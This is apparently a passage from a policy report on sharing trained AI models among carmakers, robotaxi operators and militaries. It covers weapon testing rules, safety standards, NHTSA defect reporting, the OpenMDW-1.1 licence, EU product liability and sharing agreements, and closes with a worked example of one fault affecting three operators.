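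The testing rule covers more weapons and more kinds of change. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must be verified and tested, with automated tools wherever feasible, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. A change that gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a new search mode, requires extra tests of that state. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that require more testing. Testers must confirm that the weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. A service therefore has to be able to retrain quickly and show that retraining broke nothing, which is hard to do in minutes without a prepared set of automated tests.

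The directive has gaps that matter for shared models. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so a surveillance drone can run the same detector without any of these checks, even if its detections guide another aircraft's strike. Exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so the AUKUS teams would not have needed the second approval to swap models in their trials. Weapons whose targets a person selects, and some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles, are exempt from the senior review but still need the tests. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rule.

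These rules may change soon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by early September, and reviewed every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text still applies.

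Counter-drone weapons already have a faster approval process. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises an order that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September. The order bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It also requires them to use one another's test results when they face the same threat. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November.

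Reusing test results makes sense when the system is unchanged and the surroundings are similar. But "the same threat" is a poor measure of similarity for a learned detector. An Army detector that finds small drones against a desert sky may miss the same drones against waves. Similarly, the aircraft detector that Cody and colleagues trained on data from Southern California lost accuracy in Northern California. An approver who receives another service's results should ask where the testers filmed and whether anyone has retrained the model since.

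The directive also requires a legal review when a service acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, including Australia, Britain and Ukraine, to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the duty as covering weapons modified after an earlier review, and as applying to a weapon's buyer as well as its maker. If Britain shares a targeting model with Australia, Australia therefore has to do its own review, and a lawyer can't do that properly without the model's error rates on Australian aircraft and against Australia's likely targets. Hegseth's order gives lawyers about ten days per counter-drone weapon once they have the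 required information.

### What the technical standards ask for

Companies follow technical standards voluntarily, unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. Three matter most for shared driving models.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog. Under this standard, companies that divide the work should agree who does which part. A supplier may develop a component against assumed conditions, which the carmaker must then confirm. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, from the choice of training data to monitoring in service, and calls for a safety case for the AI. A carmaker that buys a trained model needs the supplier's share of the evidence for that case, or a substitute. NVIDIA, for example, offers Alpamayo's written explanations of its decisions to support work under ISO/PAS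 8800, but these don't replace a record of the training data.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, including bought-in components and parts carried over from earlier products. If a supplier withholds information, the operator has to fill the resulting gap in the safety case with its own tests.

### Reporting a defect in a bought-in part

American recall law makes the vehicle manufacturer responsible for any safety defect in the vehicle, including defects in original equipment bought from another company. FindLaw's *Defect and noncompliance responsibility* reproduces the federal rule. In an old letter, NHTSA applied it to a defective fan, which the vehicle manufacturers would have had to recall and fix.

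According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49. Transportation § 49.573.3*, who must report a defective part depends on how many vehicle makers bought it. If only one did, a report from either the supplier or the vehicle maker counts for both. If several did, the supplier must report on the part and each vehicle maker must report on its own vehicles. A company must file within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists.

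NHTSA has treated software as vehicle equipment since at least 2016, so a supplier that licenses a finished driving system to five carmakers fits the rule well. Who has to file is much less clear when the buyer changes the system. A fine-tuned model is mostly the supplier's work, so the supplier could reasonably be asked to report on it. A distilled student has entirely new weights, and its developer may never have paid the supplier or told it the student exists. The Waymo recalls don't settle this, because Waymo filed its driving system as its own original equipment and left the field for an outside supplier empty. Until NHTSA or a court settles the question, a supplier that finds a dangerous fault would be wise to file.

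### What an open licence leaves to the operator

NVIDIA publishes the Alpamayo models under a licence called OpenMDW-1.1. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) gives the full text. Dolan works for the Linux Foundation, which maintains the licence, and submitted it in August to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. According to the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA has also announced plans to use the licence for future versions of GR00T, its family of robot models.

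| Subject | What OpenMDW-1.1 provides | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Free permission to use, change and sell the model | Get permission from anyone else who has rights in it |
| Quality | No warranty, even against defects that nobody could have discovered | All testing and other checks |
| Faults found later | No promise to warn users or repair the model | Look out for notices and decide when to stop the machines |
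| Adapted copies | Companies that pass one on must keep the licence and notices | Ask what they changed |
| Compensation | None from the providers | Buy insurance or pay from its own funds |

OpenMDW does not require people who modify a model to state that they did so, which Dolan lists as a difference from Apache 2.0, another common open licence. A company could fine-tune Alpamayo, introduce a shortcut and publish the result without mentioning the change. The OpenMDW licence also ends if the operator sues someone for patent or copyright infringement by the model, unless the other side sued first. The operator would then have no right to run the model, even if its fleet depends on it. Suing over a defect does not end the licence.

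Operators can warn a supplier more easily than the supplier can warn them. NVIDIA has channels where developers can report security vulnerabilities and problems with a model's quality. But the Alpamayo family has been downloaded over 500,000 times, and downloaders don't have to tell NVIDIA what they build with it. A supplier that wants to warn every operator can therefore only post a notice and hope they read it. An operator that builds on open weights should subscribe to the model's public pages, record exactly which version it used, and tell the supplier that it is running the model.

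This arrangement is fair in one respect, since the operator pays nothing and NVIDIA cannot test a model for trucks it has never seen. A small operator may still be better off with a paid licence, because it may not have the staff to do the work that the free one leaves to it.

### Who pays for an injury

A licence binds only the parties that accept it. A cyclist hit by a truck has not accepted OpenMDW-1.1, so its terms don't stop her from suing the truckmaker or NVIDIA. In the United States she would rely on ordinary law. According to the guide in the National Law Review, the main questions are whether the design was defective, whether the company tested it adequately and warned of its limits, and whether the manufacturer and supplier took reasonable care in developing and monitoring it. The guide adds that records of this work will often be a company's best evidence that it acted responsibly.

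The EU is about to make such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. She can claim against the manufacturer of the vehicle and against the manufacturer of a defective component, such as a base model. If both are liable, she can collect the full amount from either, and the two manufacturers then dispute how to divide it. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes her.

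Several of the directive's rules bear on shared models:

- A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The original manufacturer stays responsible for changes that it authorised or agreed to. A court might treat a licence to fine-tune as agreement, though this is untested.
- A component maker escapes liability if the defect comes from the design of the product around it. NVIDIA could use this defence if a truckmaker mounted the cameras twice as high as in the training data.
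- A manufacturer can be liable for a fault that appears after sale if it comes from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. An operator that cannot get the supplier's training and test records may not be able to defend itself.

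The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a carmaker builds such software into a car, an injured person can claim against the carmaker but not the software's developer. A university that publishes a driving model would probably be exempt. NVIDIA gives Alpamayo away, but it promotes the model for commercial use and sells the computers that run it, so a court could easily decide that the release was commercial.

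The directive does not cover operators' own losses. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and damage to data and property that they do not use exclusively for work. If a fault in a base model grounds 200 robotaxis for two months, the operator can recover its lost income only through its contract or under national law.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim of a crash that an automated vehicle caused while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If the insured person made software alterations that the policy prohibits, or failed to install a software update that they knew was critical to safety, the insurer can refuse to cover that person's own injuries and try to recover what it paid to others. An operator should therefore get its insurer's written consent before fine-tuning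 a model.

### What a sharing agreement should settle

The law leaves many questions between supplier and operator open. Article 25 of the AI Act does require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, covering information and technical access, but it exempts most free and open-source components. For cars, drones and weapons, the two companies have to write the terms for themselves. The agreement should settle at least the following:

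- **Documents.** The supplier should provide the safety case with its assumptions, the test results including the failures, a list of known faults, counts of the training recordings by condition, and the names of any parent models. The Pentagon already requires something similar of its programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since September 2026, that makes teams record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to produce or test software.
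- **Notice of faults in both directions.** The duty should begin with a well-founded suspicion, because waiting for proof may take months. Each side might have 24 hours to report anything that could injure someone. The supplier should pass the warning to every other operator without naming the one that found the fault, or operators will hesitate to report.
- **Logs.** The operator should keep recordings of each incident with the exact model version, and the supplier should have access to them for finding the cause. The operator needs access to the supplier's records if a court or regulator asks. In the EU, both should keep them for at least ten years, since that is usually how long an injured person has to bring a claim.
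- **Rights to test.** The operator should be able to run the model as often as it likes, scan it for backdoors and show the results to regulators. Some commercial licences restrict testing or the publication of results.
- **Version control.** The supplier should never change the model without notice, which the National Law Review's guide identifies as a common problem with outside vendors. The operator should decide when to install an update, and the supplier should keep the previous version available and supported for a stated period.
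- **Withdrawal.** The agreement should name who can order the machines to stop, and how they do it safely. A supplier that could switch off the model remotely might stop a truck in a motorway lane. The operator also needs a right to keep running a known version under restrictions if the supplier goes bankrupt or drops the product.

When several operators share a model, one fault can lead them all to claim compensation at once, and the supplier may be unable to pay them in full. Suppose a supplier promises three operators up to $20 million each, and one fault costs each of them $15 million. The supplier owes $45 million. If its insurance pays at most $25 million and it has little money of its own, each operator receives about $8.3 million, although its contract covers the full $15 million. An operator should ask how much cover the supplier has in total and how many other customers would share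 it.

### Example: one fault and three operators

Suppose an American supplier licenses a base model to three companies. Truckmakers A and B fine-tune it and sell driverless trucks to American haulage firms. Company C fine-tunes it for robotaxis that it builds and runs in Hamburg under an EU approval. In March 2027 the supplier discovers that the base model often fails to detect people who are kneeling, as road workers do.

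| Who gives notice | To whom | Under which rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A, B and C | The contracts |
| Supplier | NHTSA | 49 CFR 573.3(f), if the model still counts as the supplier's equipment |
| A and B, each for its own trucks | NHTSA | 49 CFR 573.3(f) |
| A and B | The haulage firms that own the trucks | US recall law, normally by letter within 60 days of the report |
| C | The authority that approved its robotaxis | EU vehicle approval law, if the fault presents a serious risk |

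The supplier's warning to the operators is the most urgent and has the weakest legal backing. A and B would eventually learn of the fault through the NHTSA filing, and C could read about it because NHTSA publishes recalls. But no vehicle rule clearly requires the supplier to call C in Hamburg. The supplier risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and someone is hurt, which is a strong reason to call, but the claim would come only after the injury.

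Each operator then has to test its own version. Suppose A's trucks have the fault, but B's trucks now see kneeling people well because B added thousands of pictures of road workers to its training data. A has to report the defect and repair its trucks. Read literally, the regulation also requires a report from B, because it covers every maker that installed the defective part and does not provide for one that has already fixed the part by retraining it. B should send its test results to NHTSA and ask whether it must report. If A were the supplier's only American customer, one report from either A or the supplier would be enough.

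C may restrict its robotaxis to streets without roadworks while it prepares a repair. The repaired model is a new software version, so C has to assess it under UN Regulation 156. If the repair affects what the authority approved, C also needs the authority's agreement before installing it. A and B can install their repaired models as soon as they are satisfied with them, which is faster but leaves the judgement to them alone.

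If B were the US Army and its vehicle were armed, the public might never hear of the fault. Directive 3000.09 would require the Army to test the repaired version but not to tell the supplier's civilian customers about the fault, and secrecy rules might prevent the Army from telling them. If the supplier had released the model under OpenMDW-1.1, there would be no contractual duty to warn anyone, and the supplier might not know that A, B and C existed.

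Suppose one of C's robotaxis hits a kneeling worker before the warning arrives. If C put the car into service after 9 December 2026, the new EU rules let the worker claim full compensation for his injuries from either C or the supplier. If C put the car into service before then, the 1985 directive applies. It is less certain that a model counts as a product under that directive, so the worker would do better to claim against C.
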